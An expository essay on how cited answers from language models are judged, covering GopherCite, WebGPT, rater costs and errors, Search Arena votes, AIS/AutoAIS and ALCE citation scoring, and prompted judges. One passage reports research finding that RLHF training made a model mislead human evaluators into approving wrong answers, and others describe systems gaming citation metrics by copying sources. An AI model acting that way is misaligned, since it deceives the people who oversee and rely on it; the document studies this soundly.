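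Refusing some questions raises the share of good answers but also removes some good ones. If GopherCite answers all of 100 Natural Questions, it gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it attempts only 70 and 90% of those answers are good, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. The 30 refusals therefore remove about 13 bad answers and about 17 good ones. On ELI5 the tradeoff is better, as 30 refusals remove about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much more harm an unsupported answer does than a refusal.

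One threshold works for all questions, which is a little surprising because scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero. The supported-and-plausible task may have provided a common scale, because raters gave an absolute verdict on each answer. Sparrow's developers later made such a scale more explicit by having raters flag comparisons in which every answer was poor and training the reward model to give those answers negative scores.

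### Supported answers that were false

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) wrote on DeepMind's website that participants had found GopherCite's answers correct, with satisfactory evidence, about 80% of the time, but the participants had judged whether answers were plausible and supported. When Filan asked how many of the passing answers were true, Irving said he didn't think the team had a good estimate, although he believed false ones were quite infrequent. Some of Sparrow's researchers did check, by looking up the claims from 100 conversations in outside sources. They judged around 80% of the answers true or mostly true, but stressed that false ones were not hard to find for anyone who tried.

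Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions that OpenAI had used for WebGPT, and had the same answers rated twice. Raters who saw each claim with its quote judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible. Raters who saw only the claim, next to lists of known correct and incorrect answers, judged 22.4% truthful and 22.2% both truthful and informative. At least 36.9% of all the answers were therefore rated supported and plausible but not truthful.

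Gopher without quotes scored 21.2% on the combined measure, so learning to cite had made almost no difference to the score. Its answers were truthful more often, at 31.0%, but fewer of them were informative. WebGPT had reached 54% on the combined measure. The two systems had different base models and gathered evidence differently, so we can't attribute the gap to the questions their raters answered.

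One TruthfulQA question asks what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page titled "Red Bull", which says that the company's slogan is "it gives you wings". The quote is exact, so it passes the software check, and the answer is plausible because "wings" is a natural reply in conversation. The quote supports the answer if the rater takes it to mean that Red Bull's advertising promises wings, which is true. It does not support the claim that people who drink Red Bull grow wings, because a company's slogan can be literally false.

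The raters marked the answer as supported, although their instructions said to reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest they had noticed that claims like this one were not literally true. Menick and colleagues say that the training data contained no such edge cases, so their quality checks had missed the problem. GopherCite made a similar error with fiction. It answered that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and cited a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* as evidence.

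Better instructions might have caught both errors, but they would not have given the model a good alternative. Every answer needs a quote, and few people have written that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow. A true answer would therefore have counted as unsupported, while the false one had a quote that looked close enough. The model can do well when someone has written a correction. Asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the 10% myth.

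Refusing to answer the Red Bull question would have been safer, but the refusal threshold uses the same reward model, which was trained on the same kind of judgments and might well score the answer highly. Requiring supporting quotes also excludes some obviously true claims. To support the claim that no US president was an AI researcher, a model would have to quote every president's occupation. Menick and colleagues suggest letting a model argue from common sense as well as from quotes. They also suggest that it could ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true within an advertisement.

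### How close the Supported question is to entailment

Without its exceptions, GopherCite's Supported question would be nearly an entailment task. The rater receives a short text and a claim, assumes the text is reliable, looks nothing up, and decides whether the text is enough to establish the claim. FEVER's annotators had done almost the same thing, so FEVER's labels could be used in place of ratings.

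The raters' task still differed from checking entailment. Raters had to be convinced, which is a looser standard and varies from person to person. They also had to reject a claim they knew to be false, even if the quote established it, whereas such knowledge doesn't affect entailment. And since many claims were only a word or two long, raters had to use the question to complete them, and the Red Bull judgment went wrong at this step. An automated entailment check would need the claims completed in the same way first.

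WebGPT's final verdict can't be converted this way. For the two answers about crows, an entailment check could show which claims the references establish, but not whether the uncited tip about peanuts is common knowledge, whether the sources are trustworthy, or whether the more helpful answer should win.

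## What human ratings cost and where raters go wrong

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues collected 21,548 comparisons, which took about ten minutes each, and 6,209 demonstrations, which took about fifteen. These averages imply about 3,600 hours for the comparisons and 1,550 for the demonstrations, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. The contractors earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per task. At an assumed $25 an hour, the work would have cost about $130,000 in total, with each comparison costing a little over $4.

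Quality control also took time. Candidates first did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The shared set of about 100 comparisons, used to measure how often raters agreed, would have taken 56 contractors up to 930 hours, though the total above may already include some of that time.

### Finding raters and keeping ratings current

Menick and colleagues, who built GopherCite, screened out most of their candidate raters. They used a crowdsourcing platform to recruit people in the United Kingdom who had a university degree and spoke English as their first language. Each of the first 100 candidates judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. To pass, a candidate had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on support, on plausibility and on preference. Only 24 passed, so the team collected about 83 test ratings for every person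 it admitted. After three more rounds, it had 113 raters.

If we ignore ties and look only at preferences, a candidate must match the researchers on 17 of 20 comparisons to pass. Someone who agrees with them 80% of the time in the long run would have about a 41% chance of passing, and someone who agrees 90% of the time would have about a 13% chance of failing. A longer test would sort people more reliably, but the researchers had to rate every test item themselves first.

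Ratings also go out of date as the policy's answers change. Menick and colleagues repeated their cycle of rating and training four times for short factual questions and twice more for ELI5. They collected about 27,400 human-rated comparisons, not counting those they made from FEVER's labels. If three people rated each comparison, as three did when the same pool evaluated finished systems, the raters gave about 82,000 verdicts.

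Testing a system takes ratings too. To keep the cost manageable, the team tested GopherCite on small sets of questions. It began with 307 from Natural Questions, but raters could skip questions, and only 115 ended up with a rating for every system. This is why the intervals around GopherCite's results are so wide. To estimate a rate $p$ to within $\pm h$ with 90% confidence, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \, p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

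questions. For a rate near 80% and a margin of two points, $n$ is about 1,080, which means some 3,250 ratings per system with three raters per question. With 115 questions the margin was about six points, too wide to show whether reinforcement learning really lowered the best-of-64 result.

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI also called human evaluations noisy and expensive. They used these evaluations sparingly when choosing training settings and put less effort into tuning their two smaller models. As early as 2021, their second reward model scored answers in place of raters in some experiments, although it had been trained on raters' judgments.

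### Scoring every answer in a training run

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy writes. Menick and colleagues report 16,640 episodes for GopherCite's run, with one answer per episode. The true number may be twice that, because 520 training steps at their stated batch size of 64 make 33,280 episodes, and the run covered 24,371 different questions, more than 16,640 episodes could cover.

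Suppose that the policy writes paragraphs with eight claims each (an assumed figure), and that a person makes two checks on each claim: whether the evidence supports it, and whether its citations all contribute to that support. One run then requires

$$16{,}640 \times 8 \times 2 = 266{,}240$$

judgments, or twice as many with the larger count of episodes. At one minute per judgment, also an assumption, the smaller figure comes to about 4,400 hours, more than all of WebGPT's comparisons took. And one run is seldom enough. Menick and colleagues compared two values for each of two training settings before they chose.

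In their survey of attribution, Li and colleagues put the typical cost of annotating one combination of query, answer and reference at about $1, a figure they credit to Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). If each claim has one reference and the price covers both checks, scoring the run with human raters would cost about $133,000.

Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had people score answers during training, because a reward model supplied the scores. The savings from an automated judge therefore come from replacing the human ratings that developers need to build a reward model and keep it current. An automated judge also makes claim-by-claim scoring affordable. Nakano and colleagues thought that breaking their ten-minute task into much simpler ones was a promising idea, but doubted that they could do it easily.

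Automated checks cost money as well. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better answer. The team used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims, but only for about 800 of 24,069 conversations. They said that the pages were difficult to download and that calling the language model was expensive. Each conversation contains two answers with roughly six citations each, so checking them all would have meant judging roughly 290,000 pairs of claim and citation, about as many judgments as in the imagined training run. This was a university group working in 2025, and a large company could presumably have paid for more checks.

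### Cheaper judgments from people

The cheapest way for developers to cut the cost without giving up human judgment was to reuse existing annotations. Natural Questions pairs many of its questions with a short answer and a paragraph of evidence, so a template can turn them into cited answers at almost no cost. Menick and colleagues tried this for imitation training, but the resulting models were poor and their answers lacked variety. FEVER's labels, which they reused for the reward model, were a better fit because they already recorded whether evidence supported a claim.

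GopherCite made a second saving by having people judge answers instead of writing them. It collected about 13,700 rater-approved answers for imitation training, more than twice the number of demonstrations WebGPT had. The drawback is that the model can learn only from answers it could already write.

Votes from ordinary users are cheaper still. *Search Arena* reports 12,652 votes on cited answers, collected through a website that 11,650 people in 136 countries used between 18 March and 8 May 2025. At WebGPT's pace, the same number of paid comparisons would take about 2,100 hours. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others could use the votes to train reward models, perhaps combined with more objective measures such as whether citations match their claims.

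These voters receive no training and no list of priorities. Their one advantage over paid raters is that they wrote the question themselves and know what they wanted from it. Only about a fifth of the questions were simple requests for a fact. The rest asked for analysis, recommendations, guidance and the like, for which no single answer is correct. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from random votes. The votes therefore carry information, but they are a noisy record of personal preference, and support is only one of the things that could influence them.

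### What users reward besides support

To find out what influenced the votes, Miroyan and colleagues fitted a statistical model similar to the one used to train reward models. Each system has a strength $\theta$, and each measured feature of an answer has a weight $\beta_k$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k\Big).$$

Here $z_k$ is the normalized difference between the two answers on feature $k$. A positive weight means that, between equally strong systems, users tend to choose the answer with more of that feature. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, so a one-unit difference raises an even chance of being chosen to about 55%. Length mattered more, with a weight of 0.334, which raises the chance to about 58%.

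The team counted supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations separately in the 800 conversations with checked citations. The weight was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, which correspond to 57.1% and 56.8%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. In these votes, irrelevant citations were associated with a preference for the answer almost as strongly as supporting ones were.

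Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational. A thorough answer may contain more citations of both kinds, and users may have chosen it for its thoroughness. The labels could also explain part of the result. Some citations that the language model labeled irrelevant were near misses, such as a citation to a page on a related subject or one attached to a claim that went slightly beyond its source. If the model often confused near misses with real support, the two weights would move closer together even if users could tell the difference.

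Other results from the same site count against the idea that users simply reward citations. Models that reason at length before answering cited fewer sources than comparable models that don't, yet they generally won more votes. The team also compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, with the citations hidden. Overall, users preferred the version with search in 143 cases and the version without in 156, with 245 ties. On requests for a fact, however, they preferred the version with search by a statistically significant margin. Since they saw no citations, they seem to have valued the information that search provided there.

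The correlation is a problem for training even if the irrelevant citations didn't sway the raters, because a reward model learns whatever predicts the votes. If irrelevant citations tend to appear in winning answers, and nothing else in the answers explains the wins better, the reward model may give credit for them. The policy can then raise its score by adding citations, which is easier than finding better evidence. No experiment in *Search Arena* trained a policy this way, so the size of this effect is unknown.

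GopherCite's instructions had required raters to trust Wikipedia, but users did not share that trust. With the number of citations held fixed, users were slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia (a weight of −0.071) and slightly more likely to choose answers that cited technology sites (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) or social media (0.057). The users weren't necessarily wrong, because when Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or that the question needed recent news. In one example about sport, the user preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more up-to-date information.

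### Useful answers with poor citations

Voters on a website may never open the cited pages, but Liu and colleagues had 34 annotators judge the citations. In early 2023, the researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write cited answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Annotators rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that an answer was helpful and informative. They also judged whether each sentence's citations fully supported it, and whether each citation gave full, partial or no support.

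Partial support needed a special rule. Suppose that a sentence says cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each half. Neither page is enough alone, but together they establish the whole sentence, so both deserve credit. Liu and colleagues therefore defined citation precision as

$$\frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{partial}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{\text{full}}$ the number that give full support. $T_{\text{partial}}$ counts citations with partial support, but only where the citations together fully support the sentence and none of them does so alone.

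On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Higher perceived usefulness went with lower citation precision, with a correlation of −0.96. Thousands of individual ratings on a five-point scale would rarely correlate this strongly, so the figure probably comes from the four engines' averages. Four data points are too few to tell which of the many differences between the engines was responsible.

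Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. An engine that copies sentences from its sources will score well on citation precision, since a page supports its own words, but some of those sentences will have little to do with the question. If so, annotators were right to find such answers less useful. GopherCite's answer about strawberry seeds also had a perfect quote but no explanation.

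The audit is therefore weak evidence that bad citations fool people, but better evidence that raters should be asked about usefulness and support separately. The annotators found a great many unsupported sentences when asked to look for them, and a single rating of an answer's helpfulness would not have revealed any of these. WebGPT's reward model learned only from overall judgments.

### Training on approval

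In *Search Arena* and the 2023 audit, people rated answers from existing systems. Training on ratings adds a further risk, because the model changes in response to them and may become better at winning approval than at being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests this with a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The experiment used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, and APPS, a set of programming problems, because software can check the answers to both. The researchers recruited people from universities and through Upwork, a freelancing site, to evaluate the model's answers from before and after training.

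They measured how often each version of the model was correct and how often people believed it was. An invented example shows why they needed both measures. Suppose the original model gets 50 out of 100 questions right and people approve 60 of its answers. If the trained model gets 52 right and people approve 75, most of the increase in approval has come from wrong answers.

The researchers also measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people judged to be correct. They computed it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, a model that learned to solve the easy questions would be left with errors on the hard ones, where people are more easily mistaken, and its false positive rate would rise even if it had not become more persuasive. On the same questions, a higher rate for the trained model must come from how it presents its wrong answers,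 unless it comes from chance or differences between evaluators.

The researchers expected that if training made the model more misleading, approval would rise out of proportion to correctness and people would make more errors, including more false positives. They report that RLHF had this effect on both tasks, even though nobody instructed the model to deceive. They call the effect "U-Sophistry".

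The result bears on cited question answering by analogy. QuALITY's questions are about a long text, whereas GopherCite's raters saw a short quote. They could read it in full and compare every word with the claim, which leaves less room for a misleading answer. WebGPT's raters had several claims and quotes to compare, which is closer to the experiment's conditions. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning made WebGPT or GopherCite more persuasive in this way. The Red Bull answer is not evidence of it, because it came from an imitation-trained model with best-of-16 sampling.

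### Why developers automated, and what better rating can fix

Most of these findings came too late to explain why developers turned to automated judges. Li and colleagues wrote in a 2023 survey that human evaluation was costly and slow, which made automated methods more appealing. They listed several evaluations that already used entailment models to decide whether a reference supported an answer. By then, raters were already known to disagree, and both OpenAI and DeepMind had warned that models might choose misleading evidence. But the experiment on RLHF didn't appear until 2024, and the analysis of users' votes didn't appear until 2025. Both are reasons to be careful with human ratings now.

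How much better rating would help depends on whether raters make an error independently or share it. The estimate from WebGPT's agreement rate was that a rater finds the right verdict about 84% of the time. If three such raters judge independently, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

or about 93%. The improvement triples the cost. Careless work is cheaper to remove. Before each new task, Menick and colleagues gave raters four easy examples and discarded the data from anyone who got more than one wrong, which was about 15% of them.

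Neither measure helps when all the raters make the same mistake, such as accepting an advertising slogan as evidence. Screening can even make shared mistakes more common. GopherCite's researchers chose raters who agreed with them, so any misunderstanding the researchers had would have passed into the ratings. Mistakes on cases the researchers never thought to include in the test would have passed through too. Menick and colleagues suggest having people or models search for such cases deliberately.

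Clearer instructions can also help, for example on what counts as common knowledge. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Annotators have less to decide under this rule, but answers are marked down for leaving obvious facts uncited. Nakano and colleagues also adjusted their procedure as they went along. They removed the option to flag bad questions because raters were overusing it, and towards the end they required a rating for unsupported information in every comparison.

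Some apparent errors by raters were faults in the instructions. When DeepMind had raters compare GopherCite's answers with Reddit answers, the raters often chose based on structure. DeepMind had instructed them that "Convincing answers are better", that an answer should have enough detail to convince the reader, and that they should not open any of the cited pages. A rater who followed these instructions would prefer a confident, well-organized answer whether or not its source supported it. DeepMind used this comparison only for evaluation, so it didn't affect GopherCite's training.

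Expert raters can catch errors that other raters have no way of noticing, especially errors about sources. Li and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Malaviya and colleagues, in which specialists assessed cited answers in their own fields. Attributions were incomplete in 35% of cases in medicine and 31% in law, and the experts judged that 51% of attributions came from unreliable sources. These figures don't measure how much better the experts were than ordinary raters, which would require both groups to judge the same answers. GopherCite's raters saw too little of each source to judge whether it was reliable.

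Expertise could also help raters spot cherry-picked evidence. A sleep researcher might know of the nine studies that the answer about a supplement left out, while a warning about cherry-picking would not help a rater who had never heard of them. But persuasive errors can mislead experts too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes its evaluators as experts and reports that training the model with RLHF still made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

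## How an automated judge decides whether a source supports a claim

To automate the judgment of support, researchers needed a rule that depended less on the individual rater than GopherCite's test of whether the evidence was convincing. A team at Google published such a rule, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in December 2021. The team wrote it for human annotators, but it was close enough to entailment that other Google researchers were using a classifier to apply it within a year.

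### A written rule for human annotators

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* defines a statement $s$ as attributable to a set of passages $P$ if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$". For example, an encyclopedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 years old when the album came out is attributable to this paragraph because the dates imply it, even though the paragraph doesn't mention his age.

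In a conversation, the answer might be only "he was 25 years old". The annotator then applies the test to a paraphrase that has the same meaning outside the conversation, such as the full statement about Harrison and his album. The paper calls this paraphrase an explicature. If an answer has no clear explicature, such as "the band was The Beatles" when nobody has mentioned a band, the annotator fails it without checking the source.

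Annotators therefore answered two questions. They first read the conversation and the answer without the source, and decided whether they could interpret all the information in the answer. If they could, they then saw the source and decided whether it fully supported all of that information. The researchers hid the source at first because people tend to be forgiving and may use it to fill gaps in a badly worded answer. Five annotators judged each example. Under their strict instructions, an answer failed if it slightly changed a detail, left out important context, or contained even one unsupported phrase.

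Under this rule, annotators judge only whether the source's text supports the claim. Unlike WebGPT's raters, they don't rate the source's trustworthiness or the answer's helpfulness, and they can't exempt claims that are common knowledge.

Some cases still require judgment. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the annotator has to add the times, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions.

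### Handing the rule to a classifier

The automated version of the rule is called AutoAIS. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) applied it to systems that answer a short question and cite one Wikipedia paragraph. The entailment classifier treats the paragraph as given (the premise) and tests the question together with its answer (the hypothesis). For the question "when did the first dinosaurs live" and the answer "230 million years ago", the classifier in effect tests whether the paragraph entails that the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago.

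The classifier is a version of T5, a Google language model, with 11 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on six collections of labelled text pairs. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it outputs "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis. Bohnet and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to "1" as the score, rather than the output itself. An answer passes if its score is 0.5 or higher, and a system's overall result is the share of its answers that pass.

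The AIS definition did not specify how confident the hearer must be, and the threshold is one way to set that level. With two possible labels, a threshold of 0.5 means that entailment must be at least as likely as not, according to the classifier. A developer who worried more about false claims of support could raise the threshold to 0.9 but would lose some good answers.

The training pairs determine what the classifier learns to detect. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automated methods for checking one text against another, describes several of these collections. In PAWS, many pairs contain nearly the same words in a different order. In one pair, Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played the drums in the first sentence, and the two men's roles are swapped in the second. A program that only counted shared words would wrongly judge that one sentence supports the other. For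 VitaminC, annotators took Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual revision and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. The training data also includes FEVER, so the standard entailment judge learned partly from the same labels that Menick and colleagues had turned into comparisons for GopherCite's reward model.

That judge is often called TRUE, after the title of the comparison. *TRUE* converted the labels of all its datasets to two values, consistent and inconsistent, and the classifier's output has the same limitation. A page that says the bridge opened in 1933 contradicts the answer "1932", while a page about the bridge's paintwork doesn't mention the opening date. Both should get a low score, so the score alone doesn't distinguish a contradiction from a lack of evidence.

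AutoAIS also merges the two questions that annotators answered separately. The classifier receives the answer and the source together, an arrangement the AIS team avoided with human annotators, and no earlier step checks whether the answer makes sense alone. A vague answer could therefore pass because the source clarifies it.

AutoAIS doesn't need a reference answer. Bohnet and colleagues give the example of a question about when Clemson last won the college football national championship. The dataset's answer was 2016, but a system answered 2018 and cited a paragraph listing wins in both years. A comparison with the reference would have marked 2018 as wrong.

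### Scoring a long answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark called ALCE, which includes a way to score paragraph-length answers. Software splits the answer into sentences and collects the passages that each sentence cites, up to three passages of about 100 words each. It joins these passages into one text, with each title above its passage. The classifier takes the joined text as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis.

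Let $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ be 1 if the classifier finds entailment and 0 otherwise. A statement $s_i$ with the set of citations $\mathcal{C}_i$ has

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \mathcal{C}_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(\mathcal{C}_i), s_i) = 1,$$

and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

Citation precision requires a verdict on each citation. A citation $c_{i,j}$ is irrelevant if it fails to support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement without it:

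$$\phi(c_{i,j}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(\mathcal{C}_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}), s_i) = 1.$$

A citation counts as precise if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's citation precision is the average over all its citations. A second source that repeats the first does not lower precision, because it supports the statement by itself. Gao, Yen and colleagues intended this because people often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

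Suppose an answer about the bridge makes four statements and cites three passages, A, B and C. Passage A says that the bridge opened to traffic in May 1932 and that trams crossed it until 1961. Passage B is about the city's trams and doesn't mention the bridge. Passage C says only that the city borrowed money to build the bridge.

| Statement | Cites | Does the joined text entail it? | Recall | Precise citations |
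|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in May 1932. | A | Yes | 1 | A |
| Trams crossed the bridge until 1961. | A, B | Yes | 1 | A |
| Tolls repaid the cost of the bridge. | C | No | 0 | None |
| The bridge is the city's busiest crossing. | Nothing | Not tested | 0 | None |

Two of the four statements have support, so citation recall is 2/4. The answer also contains four citations, counting A twice. B is irrelevant because B alone doesn't support the second statement, and A supports it without B. C doesn't count because its statement has no support. Only the two citations of A count, so citation precision is also 2/4.

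Removing B would raise precision to 2/3 and leave recall unchanged. Finding a good source for the fourth statement would raise recall to 3/4, but deleting the statement would also raise it, to 2/3. ALCE requires a citation for every statement, including obvious facts and remarks such as "I'm happy to help". Gao, Yen and colleagues accepted this because almost every sentence their models wrote contained information that needed a citation.

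The scoring needs few calls to the classifier. A statement with one citation needs one call, one with two citations needs up to three, and one with three needs up to seven (one for the whole set, three for the single passages and three for the remaining pairs). Later work on training models to cite, such as *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), used both of ALCE's citation measures for evaluation.

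The test that removes one citation at a time can mark useful citations as irrelevant when they repeat each other. Suppose a sentence says a bridge opened in 1932 and carried trams until 1961. One passage gives the opening date, and two others each give the date of the last tram. Neither tram passage supports the whole sentence alone, and if either is removed, the remaining two passages still support it. The formula therefore marks both tram passages as irrelevant and gives a precision of 1/3, even though removing both would leave the tram date unsupported. The human rule that Liu and colleagues used would credit all three passages, because each supports part of the sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues point out this kind of error, but they could not automate the human rule because no existing model could reliably recognize partial support. They tried ChatGPT, and it did poorly.

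Changing the scoring method can change which model looks best. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores models with ALCE's measures and with a revised version of them. For seven models that received a few examples and then refined their citations, recall was similar under both, but precision differed. GPT-3.5-turbo's precision was 39.5% by ALCE's measure and 72.3% by the revised one, and Llama 3 8B moved from sixth place to first.

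A system can get high citation scores by copying a source and citing it, so ALCE also scores correctness and fluency. Gao, Yen and colleagues tested two versions of this shortcut on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Copying and citing the top search result scored 99.4% on both citation measures, and copying just its first two sentences scored 98.7%. The full copy was much too long and scored poorly on fluency, while the two-sentence version contained 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

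### Where the steps go wrong

Splitting an answer at sentence boundaries is simple, but a sentence can contain several claims. If one of three claims lacks support, recall is 0 when all three share a sentence, but 2/3 when each has its own. Joining a sentence's cited passages also hides misplaced citations. In one of ALCE's example answers, about student loans and mortgages, one citation follows the first half of a sentence and two follow the second half. Swapping them would mislead a reader, but the sentence would still cite the same passages, so its score would probably not change.

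A language model can split answers into single claims instead, though this adds another source of error. To check correctness on ELI5, Gao, Yen and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 extract three claims from each reference answer. They read 120 of these claims and found 112, or 93%, relevant to the question and faithful to the answer. If claims extracted from a model's answer were equally reliable and errors were independent, an answer split into eight claims would have no faulty claims about 58% of the time.

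Pronouns can become ambiguous when sentences are tested separately. "It" in "It carried trams until 1961" could refer to a bridge, a tunnel or a street, but ALCE's formula tests the sentence as it stands. ALCE's human annotators also saw the question, which the classifier did not receive. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), a system that finds sources for existing text and corrects it, rewrote each sentence to make sense alone before testing it. The rewritten sentence works like an explicature in AIS. But if the rewriting model chooses the wrong noun, the classifier will judge a claim that the answer never made.

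The two methods also differ when the evidence is spread over several passages. *RARR* tests each passage $e$ in the set of evidence $A$ separately and keeps the highest score for each sentence $s$ of the text $y$:

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{auto}}(y, A) = \underset{s \in y}{\text{avg}} \ \max_{e \in A} \ \text{NLI}(e, s).$$

The sentence about cycling needs a separate page for each half, so it should fail under this formula, because neither page alone should score highly. It should pass when checked against ALCE's joined text. But joining makes the premise longer, and *TRUE* reports that all the methods it compared performed poorly on long inputs. An irrelevant passage in the joined text could therefore keep the classifier from recognizing support in a passage that would have been enough alone.

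Another difference is that *RARR* averages the probabilities, while ALCE counts yes-or-no verdicts. If every sentence of an answer scores 0.6, the answer gets 60% under *RARR*'s method and 100% under ALCE's. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) found that yes-or-no verdicts matched its own human annotations better than averaged probabilities did.

Numbers are hard for the classifier because a wrong number changes so little of the text. In one example from *TRUE*, a summary matches its article except that it says the activist Phyllis Schlafly died at 87 instead of 92. Abbas and colleagues found that a classifier missed contradictions created by altering dates, which suggests that the weakness remained in 2026. Sums are harder still, since the classifier has to judge the film trilogy example without writing down the addition. Some statements also depend on the current date, such as "George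 Harrison died over 15 years ago". The AIS definition includes a time for this reason, but the inputs to AutoAIS and ALCE contain only the texts.

Long web pages present a more practical problem, because a classifier can accept only so much text and software usually cuts off the rest. If the supporting sentence comes after the cut, a good citation is scored as a bad one. ALCE avoids this by using 100-word passages, which are also easier for people to check, but commercial systems such as Bing Chat cited entire pages. A system can instead record where its evidence is. In an example from *LAQuer* (2025), the record points to characters 17,367 to 17,562 of a document, so a judge could read 195 characters instead of the whole document. Recording these positions adds only about 700 bytes per answer.

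ALCE also truncates answers, keeping only the text before the first line break, because models that had not learned to follow instructions often continued with irrelevant material. In a two-paragraph answer, the second paragraph and its citations would go unscored.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also prompt a general language model to judge the evidence. The T5 classifier is a language model too, but it has learned a single task from labelled pairs and returns one number. A prompted judge instead gets its task from written instructions and can reply in sentences.

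*RARR* contains an early example of such a judge, separate from its use of AutoAIS. Gao, Dai and colleagues gave Google's language model PaLM a few worked examples and prompted it to decide whether a web page disagreed with a text. In one example, the text says that a sleeping person's breathing switches between nostrils every 45 minutes, while an article gives an average of about two hours. The sample answer compares the two figures, then states that they disagree. PaLM follows the same pattern for new cases, working out what each text implies before giving its verdict.

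Written reasons help with some cases the classifier handles badly. A judge can write out the addition for the film trilogy, or note that two pages about cycling each cover half of a sentence. If the verdict is wrong, a developer can look for the step where the reasoning failed. But the reasons don't prove how the model reached its verdict, since it may have produced them afterwards.

The prompt can define more than two labels. The judge in *Search Arena* labelled citations as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting, so it could distinguish the page about paintwork from the page that gives a different year. A label for partial support would remove the flaw in ALCE's precision formula, provided the model could apply it reliably. ChatGPT failed to do so in 2023, but that is weak evidence about later models.

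Many language models can also accept far more text than a 100-word passage, so the prompt can include the question, the rest of the answer and a long page. This reduces the problems with pronouns and truncation, but the model may not use the extra text well. When Gao, Yen and colleagues gave a long-input version of ChatGPT 20 passages instead of 5, its answers on ASQA were no more correct, while GPT-4's improved slightly. The experiment tested how well the models wrote answers, not how well they judged them, but a judge also has to find the relevant lines in a long text.

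A prompted judge's verdict can depend on its instructions. For example, the quote about the bridge's construction should fail if the prompt rules out background knowledge, but could pass if the prompt allows it. Prompts are easy to change, so scores from two projects are hard to compare unless both publish the prompt and the exact model version.

Some developers break the judgment into narrower criteria. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write long research answers with citations. For each question $x$, a language model writes a list of criteria $r_k$, called a rubric, with weights $w_k$. Another language model, the judge $J$, gives the answer $y$ a 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The rubric score is

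$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}.$$

Suppose an answer fully meets a criterion with weight 2, half meets one with weight 1, and copies text word for word, which a third criterion penalizes with a weight of −1. The score is $(2 + 0.5 - 1)/3 = 0.5$. Shao and colleagues argue that concrete criteria leave less room for the judge's biases and make its scores more consistent.

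In this formula, the judge receives a criterion and the answer, but not the cited pages. A criterion may contain a fact that another model found by searching, so the judge can check whether the answer includes that fact. This check doesn't show whether the answer's citation supports the fact, and Shao and colleagues added a separate reward for citations.

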